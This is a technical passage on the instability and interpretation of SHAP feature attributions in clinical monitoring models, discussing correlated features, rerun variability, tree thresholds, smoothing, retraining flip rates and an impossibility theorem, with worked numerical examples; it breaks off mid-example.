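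A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value scores each column separately, even when two columns measure related things. In Yao and colleagues' 28-day model, haematocrit ranks first with 0.060 and the red blood cell count fourth with 0.040, although both measure how many red cells the blood contains. A column's rank can also depend on how it represents its measurement. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that dividing age into different ranges can change its rank, and that someone can deliberately choose ranges that change it.

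To rank signals, one should add up the signed contributions of each signal's columns for each patient, then average the absolute values of those sums across patients. If a patient's lowest, mean and latest saturation contribute +0.9, −0.4 and +0.3, saturation as a whole contributes +0.8. Adding the absolute values instead would give 1.6 and would favour signals with many columns. The signed sum still depends somewhat on the number of columns, because splitting a feature can change its total credit. The SHAP library can also cluster correlated columns and calculate Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that accounts for these groups.

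*Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (Askari, Ensafdoust and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rankings of columns and of signals can differ. The program uses two seconds of brain activity (EEG), muscle activity (EMG) and skin conductance (GSR) to tell whether a driver is braking, changing lane, accelerating or turning. Askari and colleagues first trained an XGBoost model on all 503 features. They then added up each feature's mean absolute SHAP values over the four classes and trained the final models on the 250 features with the highest totals. They selected features using only the training data, which avoids the problem in the drowsiness study. But they describe dividing the data by manoeuvre, not by driver, so the 80.9% accuracy may not hold for new drivers.

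Individual skin and muscle features were among the highest-ranked, yet EEG had three-quarters of the total SHAP weight. The study also trained models without each signal:

| Signal | Share of SHAP weight | Accuracy with this signal alone | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 75.2% | 72.9% | 16.8 points |
| EMG | 19.4% | 59.8% | 6.3 points |
| GSR | 5.4% | 40.6% | 4.8 points |

Skin conductance has little more than a quarter of the weight of muscle activity, but removing it reduces accuracy by three-quarters as much. Part of this mismatch may arise because Askari and colleagues appear to have summed absolute SHAP values, which favours the 59 EEG channels over the single skin sensor. Choosing features one at a time could also discard a useful brain signal if the credit for it is split among neighbouring electrodes, because each electrode's features could then rank too low to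 keep.

### Signs, ranks and zeros

A positive SHAP value means that a reading raised the predicted risk, not that the reading is harmful. Vasopressors can raise a predicted risk of death because doctors give them to patients whose blood pressure is already failing. Yao and colleagues caution that both vasopressor use and blood pressure depend on treatment. A patient with mostly negative contributions can still have a high predicted risk if the baseline is high.

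A high rank doesn't make a measurement clinically important, or even necessary for the prediction. Haematocrit ranked first in Yao and colleagues' 28-day ranking, but a smaller logistic regression without it performed just as well at a second hospital, with an AUROC of 0.762 against 0.763. The smaller model used the components of a standard organ-failure score, including a measure of consciousness that the full model lacked.

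A low rank is equally weak evidence that a sensor is dispensable. Hasan and colleagues suggest leaving out the electrocardiogram because heart rate and the RR interval ranked low. But these two columns measure nearly the same thing, so SHAP may have split the credit between them. A better test would be to retrain the detector without the electrocardiogram and try it on new people.

A feature can have a contribution of zero even when the model uses it. The patient's reading may be average, or the software may have set the contribution to zero. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer has by default selected only ten features for each explanation since version 0.47. With 31 predictors, as in the liver study, at least 21 would get exactly zero in each patient's explanation, even in a logistic regression that uses them all.

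## Whether a fixed model gives the same explanation twice

Even with a fixed classifier, calculating SHAP values twice for the same patient can give different results, because the program may draw different background patients or sample different sets of features. The patient's readings will also have changed a few seconds later, usually by very little.

### Comparing two explanations

Suppose a program explains one alarm twice, with these results in log-odds:

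| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Breathing rate | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Heart rate | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Blood pressure | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The distance between the two lists is the square root of the summed squared differences, √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02. That is tiny beside the total contribution of 0.86. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings instead:

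ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Four features move by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Top-k overlap divides the number of features on both top-k lists by the number on either. The two top-three lists share two features out of four, an overlap of 0.5, and the two top-one lists share none. An anaesthetist who reads only the first line would see saturation after one run and breathing after the other.

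Conversely, the rank correlation and the top-three overlap can stay high when the SHAP values change substantially. If every value doubled, both measures would be 1. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found a similar pattern in a random forest that predicts income. Patel left the forest unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range. With three equally wide ranges, the SHAP value for age typically moved by about two percentage points, 59 times as much as when Patel reran Kernel SHAP on the original ages. Yet the median rank correlation with the original explanations was 0.979, and the median top-three overlap was 1.

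The factor of 59 is large mainly because the reruns barely differed. Reruns are still the right comparison, because a change no larger than the variation between reruns is weak evidence of any other effect. For LIME, four of Patel's six ways of grouping ages changed the attribution no more than a rerun did. LIME also varied about five times as much as SHAP between reruns, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP generally more stable.

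The choice of measure can even decide which model looks more stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared retrained models. A linear model had the most stable ranking of all 47 features (a rank correlation of 0.917, against 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles), but the tree ensembles had the most stable top fives. Their many nearly irrelevant features kept changing places at the bottom of the list, where few readers would look.

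### Rerunning SHAP on the same prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use "explanation multiplicity" for the existence of several different explanations of one prediction, all produced by the same method. They trained five types of model, including random forests and XGBoost, on four data sets. To explain each prediction, they ran Kernel SHAP five times with the model fixed, drawing 100 new background rows each time. Five runs give ten pairs to compare. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables:

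| Data set | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

On the last data set, which concerns missed loan payments, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. On German Credit and Diabetes it differed in only 4 to 6%, so most of the changes there were further down the list.

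Almost no pair exceeded the distance threshold for notable disagreement. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, but the contrast with the top-three measure is partly due to their thresholds. The distance threshold comes from randomly redistributing a fixed total of 0.4 among the features. For the loan data it is about 0.12, while sampled explanations were typically within 0.01 of ones that used all the training data. Replacing a single feature is enough to exceed the top-three threshold.

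Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions (below 0.1 or above 0.9) than for those between 0.4 and 0.6, but the opposite was true for several models on the loan data. In one German Credit case, the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three features, and the number of existing credits ranged from second place to eleventh. This case was extreme, as the typical applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many small, nearly equal contributions make rankings fragile even when the prediction is confident. A monitor that watches for rare events would often make predictions of this kind when the risk is low and no reading stands out.

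The study's dataset closest to physiological monitoring has 278 features, mostly from electrocardiograms, for 420 people. For two neural networks, the top three features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs of repeated explanations. The program kept only ten nonzero contributions per explanation, so selecting those ten added to the instability.

### What exact methods remove

The loan data have ten features, so there are 1,024 possible sets of known features. Kernel SHAP evaluated them all, so the differences between runs must have come from the background rows. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. German Credit has 65,536 possible sets, and Kernel SHAP evaluated only a sample of them. As a result, 9 to 13% of pairs for the neural networks differed even when every run used all the training rows.

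Interventional TreeSHAP doesn't sample feature sets, but its explanations still depend on which background rows are drawn. Drawing 100 new patients for each run would still change the explanations, though probably less than for the neural networks. For a single decision tree on the loan data, explanations from 100 random rows had a different top three features from the full-data explanation in only 6% of comparisons. Path-dependent TreeSHAP draws no background rows, so it returns the same values every time, apart from rounding.

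For a linear model explained in log-odds, the error from sampling the background is easy to calculate. If saturation varies between background patients with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 randomly chosen patients has a standard error of 0.2. With a coefficient of −0.5, saturation's SHAP value then has a standard error of 0.1. This is too small to change the ranking in the three-reading alarm, where saturation's SHAP value exceeds breathing's by 1.5. The error is the same for every patient explained with that background.

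Saving the background rows and reusing them makes interventional TreeSHAP repeatable, but a close ranking is still not meaningful, because another equally good sample might reverse it. Summarising the background by clustering can make results steadier but further from the full-data explanation. In the decision-tree test, a background of 100 cluster centres led to a different top three in 89% of comparisons.

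Even path-dependent values depend on leaf outputs that may be based on few patients. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, keep a tree's tests fixed and ask how much each SHAP value could change if a few more patients with unknown outcomes reached the tree's leaves. In the earlier tree monitor, the leaf for low saturation and fast breathing has an output of 0.8, based on eight out of ten patients. Two more patients could change that output to anything from 8/12 to 10/12. Saturation's SHAP value of 0.48 would then lie between 0.40 and 0.50.

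### Jumps at a tree's thresholds

In a logistic regression, a small change in a reading always causes a proportionally small change in its SHAP value. A tree's output stays constant until a reading crosses one of its limits, and then it jumps. The table shows the tree monitor's path-dependent SHAP values on either side of its limits, 94% for saturation and 24 breaths a minute:

| Saturation | Breaths per minute | Output | Saturation's SHAP value | Breathing's SHAP value |
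|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 24 | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 94 | 25 | 0.1 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| 93 | 24 | 0.4 | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| 93 | 25 | 0.8 | +0.48 | +0.12 |

Between the last two rows, one extra breath a minute doubles the predicted risk and reverses the sign of breathing's SHAP value. A sudden change in the explanation is appropriate there, because the output also changes suddenly. Between the first two rows, the output stays at 0.1, but breathing's SHAP value still changes sign and saturation's changes by half, although no saturation reading has changed. This happens because SHAP values also depend on what the tree would output with other patients' readings, and fast breathing would affect the output if saturation were low.

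On a display that refreshes every few seconds, a breathing rate hovering around 24 would make the breathing bar switch repeatedly between red and blue. An ensemble has many limits at different readings, so its steps are more numerous but mostly smaller. Data can arrive fast enough for this to matter in practice. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* describes an intensive-care system with SHAP explanations in which data from bedside devices arrive in less than ten seconds.

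Baek and colleagues' table adds another source of flicker. Each column holds a reading of a certain age, so each reading moves one column along every two seconds. A single false low reading would therefore pass through 30 columns in a minute, and its contribution could change at each step as different limits applied. Adding up the contributions from each signal's columns would stop the labels from changing, but the totals could still change.

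### Small changes in the input

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, compare each case with its nearest plausible counterfactuals, which are slightly altered versions of the case that the model classifies differently. They measure how much each feature's SHAP value shifts, in log-odds, for logistic regression, a neural network, and single, boosted and bagged trees on four data sets. They warn that small, realistic changes can shift the values a lot. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because a counterfactual has a different output by design and its SHAP values must therefore add up to a different total.

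*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, found that TreeSHAP values drifted more for XGBoost than for a random forest. One possible reason is that boosting adds up its trees while a forest averages them. The difference may also come partly from units, since TreeExplainer's default scale can differ between the two models. The study used an attack algorithm to alter the inputs, so the result may not apply to ordinary sensor noise.

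An unstable explanation can accurately describe an unstable model. *DynSHAP* (2026) added random noise to patients' records and measured how much the explanations changed relative to the inputs. Explanations were least stable for a multiple sclerosis data set with sparse records. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted, so that any disturbance drastically changed its predictions and therefore its SHAP values. If so, steadier SHAP values would have hidden the overfitting.

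*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general score, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average difference between an explanation and those obtained after small changes. If Δ is the distance between the two lists at the start of this section, the score is 0.98, even though the leading feature changed. One version of the score compares neighbouring time steps and ignores whether the prediction moved, so it would give a low score to an explanation that changed correctly when a patient suddenly collapsed.

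### When the patient changes too

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied a neural network that predicts circulatory failure from 231 features recorded every five minutes. They used GradientSHAP, a SHAP approximation for neural networks, to explain its predictions for two patients already in circulatory failure. The explanations for each patient differed sharply between two neighbouring time steps. Yadav and Subbian consider this a failure of the method because they would not expect a patient's state to change much in five minutes.

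That is plausible, but two patients are a small sample, and blood pressure can change a lot in five minutes. GradientSHAP also uses random samples, so part of the difference may come from the sampling. A developer could separate these possibilities by replaying recorded data and explaining every window twice. The difference between the two explanations of a window measures the sampling noise. If explanations of neighbouring windows differ by more than that, while the readings stay within the sensor's error and the risk hardly moves, the display is unstable in a way that could mislead. The explanation should change when saturation really falls and the risk rises.

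Smoothing reduces both kinds of change. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, trained a neural network to recognise falls from the positions of 25 body joints in video clips. SHAP gives each joint a value in each frame, and their method, T-SHAP, replaces it with an average over neighbouring frames:

smoothed φᵢ,ₜ = (φᵢ,ₜ₋w + … + φᵢ,ₜ + … + φᵢ,ₜ₊w) / (2w + 1).

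Saleh and Tabatabaei chose w = 2, which averages five frames. To test the result, they removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much the network's confidence fell. T-SHAP scored 0.91 on this test and ordinary SHAP 0.89, where higher is better. T-SHAP scored 0.85 with w = 1 and 0.93 with w = 3. Light smoothing oddly did worse than none while heavier smoothing did better, so the small gain at w = 2 is weak evidence that smoothing makes explanations more accurate. They also define a measure of stability, based on frame-to-frame variation, but report the results only as "low", "medium" or "high".

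They did not choose the best-scoring window because heavier smoothing can hide brief events. Even with a five-frame window, if a joint contributes +2 in one frame and nothing in the frames around it, the smoothed value is +0.4 in each of five frames. The peak is 80% lower, and the contribution seems to begin two frames before the movement.

The formula also needs future frames. These are available in a recorded clip, but a monitor refreshed every two seconds would have to wait four seconds to show an explanation with w = 2. Saleh and Tabatabaei also tried a version that uses only current and past frames, mixing the newest values with the previous smoothed ones, and it scored 0.90. This version avoids the wait, but if the newest values get a weight of 0.3, the display takes seven updates to show 90% of a lasting change.

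Smoothing a monitor's successive explanations would also stop the bars from accounting fully for the output that triggers the alarm. If the log-odds suddenly rose by 2, the smoothed contributions would at first account for much less than the full rise. Smoothing the displayed risk as well would avoid this mismatch but delay the warning.

*DeltaSHAP* (2025) explains the change between two consecutive predictions instead of smoothing it away. A risk of 40% calls for a different response if it was 10% a moment ago than if it was 80%, and a list of contributions to the current 40% might not show the difference. For a linear model, the explanation of a change is especially simple. Subtracting one SHAP value from the next gives

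φᵢ(new) − φᵢ(old) = βᵢ(new xᵢ − old xᵢ),

so the background average cancels out, along with any sampling error in it. But like a baseline taken from the patient's own earlier hours, this explanation gives no credit to a dangerous reading that has stayed constant, so a display of changes would still need to show the level.

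## Correlated measurements and retrained models

When developers retrain a classifier on new records or with a changed setting, the new model may predict as well as the old one, but SHAP may rank the measurements differently. This is most likely when several features measure nearly the same thing, because a model can then rely on any of them and predict about equally well.

### Equal predictions, different credit

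Take again the heart rate from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and the pulse rate from a finger clip, each measured in standard deviations from its average. For one patient the ECG rate is 2.0 and the pulse rate is 1.9. Three linear models explain this patient's log-odds, measured from the baseline, with marginal SHAP:

| Model | Output | SHAP value of ECG rate | SHAP value of pulse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
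| 2 × ECG rate | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 × pulse rate | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| ECG rate + pulse rate | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

If the two readings always stay this close, no realistic test set will show which model is best. Each explanation is correct for its own model. Conditional SHAP, which also gives credit to correlated features that a model doesn't use, would narrow the gaps in the first two rows, but the reading that the model uses would still get more credit.

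### How boosting picks a favourite

In gradient boosting, each tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the model happens to use first.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. The outcome is the sum of the ECG rate and the pulse rate, which have a correlation of 0.9. Each "tree" is a straight-line fit to one of the two rates. Both rates start with a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome, so they are equally useful to the first tree. Boosting usually trains each tree on a random subset of patients, and chance differences in that subset decide which rate the first tree uses.

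Suppose the first tree uses the ECG rate. The model fits 1.9 × ECG rate and subtracts this from the outcome. This also removes most of what the pulse rate could have explained, leaving it with a covariance of only 0.19 with the remainder. The next tree uses the pulse rate and gives it a coefficient of 0.19. Together the two trees explain 96% of the variance, but the ECG rate has ten times the coefficient of the pulse rate. A different random subset could have reversed this. Many more rounds would slowly bring both coefficients to 1, but in noisy data the remaining improvement is hard to detect, and training may stop first.

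Caraker and colleagues also say that the lead reinforces itself, because the first feature is slightly more useful to later trees than the competing features. The simplified case doesn't support this when the steps are small. Boosting normally multiplies each tree's output by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the first step gives the ECG rate a coefficient of 0.19 and leaves covariances of 1.71 for the ECG rate and 1.73 for the pulse rate. The next tree should therefore use the pulse rate, and the lead disappears.

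Real trees behave less regularly than straight lines, but the experiments give the argument some support. Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the leading feature's share of its group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the explanations.

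They also trained one very large model with about 15,000 trees. Its feature rankings were less consistent across repetitions than those of any other method, with an average rank correlation of 0.938, against 0.977 for averaged explanations. But the large model also came last when the features were uncorrelated and so could not substitute for one another (0.955 against 0.973). Its prediction error on uncorrelated features was about a quarter higher than that of an ordinary tuned model, so overfitting probably explains part of its instability.

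### Random forests, lasso and ridge

A random forest trains each tree independently instead of fitting it to other trees' errors. The choice between the ECG rate and the pulse rate is therefore random in each tree, and over hundreds of trees these choices nearly balance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue informally that the ratio of two equivalent features' importances approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, with deviations proportional to one over the square root of that number.

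The top-ranked features can be unstable even when a model divides credit equally among correlated features. In the simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, random forests had a rank correlation of 0.978 over all 50 features, as high as that of the averaged boosted models. But their agreement on the top five features was only 0.375, compared with 0.863 for the averaged models. The random forests also predicted much less accurately.

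In regression, the division of credit depends on the penalty. Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which can push some coefficients to exactly zero. Ridge penalises the sum of their squares, which makes it cheaper to share an effect between two features than to load it onto one. Suppose the two readings again have a correlation of 0.9, and that in one training sample their covariances with the outcome are 0.52 for the ECG rate and 0.50 for the pulse rate. Linear regression then gives these coefficients, with a penalty strength of 0.4 for both lasso and ridge:

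| Method | ECG rate | Pulse rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Lasso | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ridge | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If another sample gives 0.50 and 0.52, the two columns swap. Without a penalty, the calculation divides the difference between the covariances by one minus the correlation, so a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 0.2 between the coefficients. Lasso moves all the credit from one reading to the other, while ridge changes each coefficient by only 0.04. Logistic regression has no simple formula like this, but the penalties pull its coefficients in the same directions, and the SHAP values change with the coefficients.

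Lasso can keep more than one feature from a correlated group. With a penalty of 0.2 in the same example, it keeps both readings, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.06. *The Attribution Impossibility* therefore overstates when it says that lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation. With ridge, the SHAP values hardly change between samples, but the order of the two readings still reverses.

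### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a well-known breast-cancer data set. Its 30 features describe cell nuclei in images of needle samples, and 21 pairs of them have correlations stronger than 0.9, mostly because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. The researchers repeated each training procedure 50 times on the same division of the data and compared the resulting rankings:

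| Procedure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best of 30 boosted models | 0.376 |
| Best of 200 boosted models | 0.339 |
| Average over boosted models with different random seeds | 0.862 |
| Random forest | 0.922 |
| DASH | 0.925 |

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) is their own method. It trains 200 boosted models with randomly chosen settings and gives each tree only 10 to 50% of the features, which forces the models to use substitutes for the missing ones. It drops the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. The figure of 0.376 reflects differences in settings as well as the random seed, because a model with a different tree depth or learning rate could be selected each time. Many developers do choose a model by picking the best performer from a set of candidates, though, and searching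 through 200 candidates instead of 30 didn't help.

*The Attribution Impossibility* reports flip rates for particular pairs of features in the same data. A flip rate measures how often retrained models disagree about which of two features is more important, and 50% amounts to a coin toss. ("Worst" features describe the largest values found in an image.)

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
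| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The last pair rarely flips because one of its features is clearly more important than the other. Each seed also changed which patients were in the test set, and this caused some of the flips in the table. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test set fixed, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

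Rerunning SHAP on one model would miss most of this instability. For a neural network on the same data, drawing a new background sample raised flip rates above 10% in 11% of pairs, while retraining the network did so in 87%. Explanations of individual predictions can change as much as global rankings. In a simulation of loan refusals with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason from some of the 25 retrained models. A monitor with overlapping features could likewise give a different main reason for the same alarm after each update.

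Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted models on each of 77 public data sets. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Six of the nine data sets they class as healthcare were affected, although one of the nine is about software defects.

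They consider 68% a low estimate, because testing 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is near 10%. But a data set counts as affected if it has even one unstable pair, and a large data set has many pairs. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the limit by luck. If 30 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it would be about 90%. The survey shows that some reordering is common, but the 68% could be too high or too low.

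### The impossibility theorem

The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* concerns any method that ranks features by importance. It starts from one premise about the models, called the Rashomon property after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, there is a model in which one has the higher attribution and another model in which the other does. The theorem then considers three requirements for a ranking:

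- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The first model uses only the ECG rate, and the second uses only the pulse rate. A complete ranking must put one of the two rates first. If that is the ECG rate, a stable ranking must put it first for both models. But the pulse rate gets more credit in the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Putting the pulse rate first would likewise make the ranking unfaithful to the first model.

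Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The checked core assumes only the Rashomon property, and nothing about SHAP, trees or the strength of the correlation. Whether the models a developer might plausibly train have this property must be tested empirically. The theorem also does not establish how often their rankings differ, since one reversal in a million retrainings would satisfy its premise.

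The order of two correlated features is completely random only if the features are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure treats them alike. Systolic and diastolic pressure are strongly related but not interchangeable, so their flip rate could be well below 50%. In a set of 32,581 real loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features and no flips, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

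It is less certain how large the difference in importance has to be, because two of the simulations give conflicting results. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two features' true effects, the flip rate is 48% in one simulation and zero in the other.

The formula for the size of a boosted model's bias needs further assumptions. In this formula, the first feature used gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of its rival, where ρ is their correlation. To derive it, Caraker and colleagues assume particular numbers of splits for each feature and an attribution proportional to the number of splits. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep. Attributions weren't proportional to splits either. The importance per split typically varied by 35% between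 models with one-split trees and by 66% between models with trees of depth six. The formula's derivation from its assumptions has been verified in Lean, but the measurements show that those assumptions fit real boosted models poorly.

They also argue that conditional SHAP can't avoid the problem when two features have equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal diagram. This follows from the same reasoning. However, their experiments on this point don't test conditional SHAP, because they used the SHAP library's interventional setting, which computes marginal values.

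### Blood pressure and a simulated children's monitor

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, used six features of 4,434 people in the Framingham heart study (sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index) to predict coronary heart disease. They trained neural networks on bootstrap samples (random resamples of the original participants) and compared SHAP rankings between networks. Systolic and diastolic pressure were the two most important features in one network, but they ranked lower in others and at the bottom in some.

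Correlation between the two pressures can explain why one loses importance when the other gains it. If both lost importance in the same network, some other feature, such as age, must have gained it. Even with only six familiar measurements, feature importance can change a lot between neural networks trained on different resamples. The result doesn't show how much it would change if a boosted model were retrained with a new seed.

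Matijevic and Yau also trained a single network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the resampled networks. In the Framingham data, the penalty reduced the average distance between the single network's predictions and the resampled networks' median prediction from 0.088 to 0.057. Steadier predictions are useful, but they don't determine how credit is divided among the measurements. For example, the three linear models at the start of this section predict almost the same risk but have different SHAP explanations.

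Djekhar, Mellal and Benacer (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *Explainable Multimodal Learning for Pediatric Vital Sign Anomaly Detection*. Their XGBoost model sorts ten-second windows of a young child's signals into seven classes, including fever, slow heartbeat and severe lack of oxygen. They trained it five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The importance rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.96 and a top-feature overlap of 0.76, so two top-feature lists typically shared about 86% of their members. Mean heart rate, movement, mean oxygen saturation and minimum oxygen saturation appeared on every list.

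All 10,000 windows were simulated, however. A program chose a condition for each child and generated signals to match, such as a high temperature for fever, so the most informative signals were largely built in. Any two of the five models also shared three-quarters of their training data. Djekhar and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the explanations are reproducible. It shows that overlapping features can both stay near the top of the ranking when each class has a strong signal of its own. Data from real children would be a much harder test, because their conditions are less distinct and their sensors less predictable.

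### Reporting a group instead of its members

The simplest remedy is again to add up the SHAP values of features that measure the same thing. In the opening example, the ECG rate and the pulse rate each get anything from 0 to 4.0, but their total is 4.0, 3.8 or 3.9. A display with one bar for "heart rate" would look almost the same after retraining.

The display would then no longer show which sensor the model used. This makes little difference until one of the sensors fails. If the finger clip slips and reports a false rate, the model that uses only the pulse rate may raise a false alarm, while the one that uses only the ECG rate will be unaffected. An engineer investigating the alarm needs the separate values.

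Someone also has to define the groups, and Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5. But correlations can form chains. If heart rate correlates with breathing rate, and breathing rate with carbon dioxide, most features can end up in one group. For a monitor, grouping by physiological signal is easier to explain, although it does not address correlations between signals.

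### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging over several models keeps the features separate and cancels some of the arbitrary choices. It works well for many pairs of features, but the most closely correlated pairs need more models. The flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area was 45% with one model, still 45% when averaged over ten, and 30% when averaged over 25.

With 50 models the reported flip rate was zero, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50, so every average of 50 models was probably the same average. Their own formula for the number of models needed is

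M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. This gives a flip rate of at most 5%. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. The same reasoning predicts a flip rate of about 14% with 50 models.

How the models differ can matter too. In the simulations with a linear outcome and a correlation of 0.9, the stability was 0.958 for a single model and 0.977 for averaging, both with DASH and with models that differed only in their random seed. With a nonlinear outcome, it was 0.811 for a single model, 0.857 with different seeds and 0.887 with DASH. Averaging improved stability more with the nonlinear outcome, but the averaged rankings were still less stable than in the linear case. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models had learned different interactions, a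 kind of disagreement that averaging doesn't remove.

The average also doesn't describe the deployed model. Suppose the hospital uses the model that reads only the ECG rate. Averaging the three explanations in the opening table gives 2.0 to the ECG rate and 1.9 to the pulse rate. The deployed model doesn't use the pulse rate, and the total of 3.9 doesn't match its output of 4.0. Caraker and colleagues therefore present DASH as an audit to run beside the deployed model, whose own SHAP values should still be recorded.

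A hospital could avoid the mismatch by deploying the models' average output. If the monitor averages the log-odds of 25 models, the average of their SHAP values, computed with the same background, exactly equals the SHAP values of the combined output because of additivity. Matijevic and Yau object that such ensembles are harder to interpret because their members use the features differently. This matters for understanding each member, but a SHAP explanation of the alarm needs only the combined output. The main drawbacks are that the hospital must run 25 models and validate the combination as a new classifier.

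### Ties and intervals

Even if two features are interchangeable, their average importance will differ slightly in any finite set of models, and which one ranks higher will be random however many models are averaged. The developer therefore needs a rule for when to leave a pair unranked. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error across retrained models, and call the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, this test can easily miss a real difference, so a pair may be left unranked only because there isn't enough evidence to order it.

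One comparison of several methods used 40 simulated pairs of features with a correlation of 0.9. The flip rate was 18.7% for a single model, and resampling the cases while keeping the same model left it almost unchanged at 18.8%. Averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%. A method that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals don't overlap had a flip rate of 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs, so its rate can't be fairly compared with that of averaging, which ranked all 40.

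Ties can also be awkward to display. Saturation may tie with breathing rate, and breathing rate with heart rate, while saturation ranks clearly above heart rate. Bars with intervals can show this, unlike a simple numbered list. The bars show the deployed model's own values, and the intervals show the range across retrained models. The reader can then see which differences would probably remain after the next update, but in a close case gets no single main reason for the alarm.

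## What it means for a model to rely on a measurement

The statement that a monitor "relies on heart rate" can mean at least four things:

- Contribution: the output for this patient differs from the baseline because of the heart rate.
- Local effect: a slightly different heart rate would change the output.
- Logical relevance: the heart rate is needed to guarantee the decision to sound the alarm or stay silent.
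- Predictive value: the model would be less accurate without the heart rate.

SHAP measures contribution. Much of the dispute over its faithfulness concerns people who read SHAP values as answers about local effect or logical relevance.

### One monitor, four answers

A made-up monitor for infants adds two terms to a baseline of −4:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × (97 − saturation) + 0.1 × (heart rate − 120).

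The average infant on the ward has a saturation of 97% and a heart rate of 120. The alarm sounds when the log-odds reach 0, which is a risk of 50%. Heart rates can be anywhere from 60 to 220, and saturation from 60 to 100%. Two infants have set off the alarm:

| | Infant A | Infant B |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, heart rate | 91%, 120 | 84%, 150 |
| Log-odds | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| SHAP value of heart rate | 0 | +3 |
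| Effect of one more heartbeat a minute | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Would the alarm sound at any heart rate? | No | Yes |

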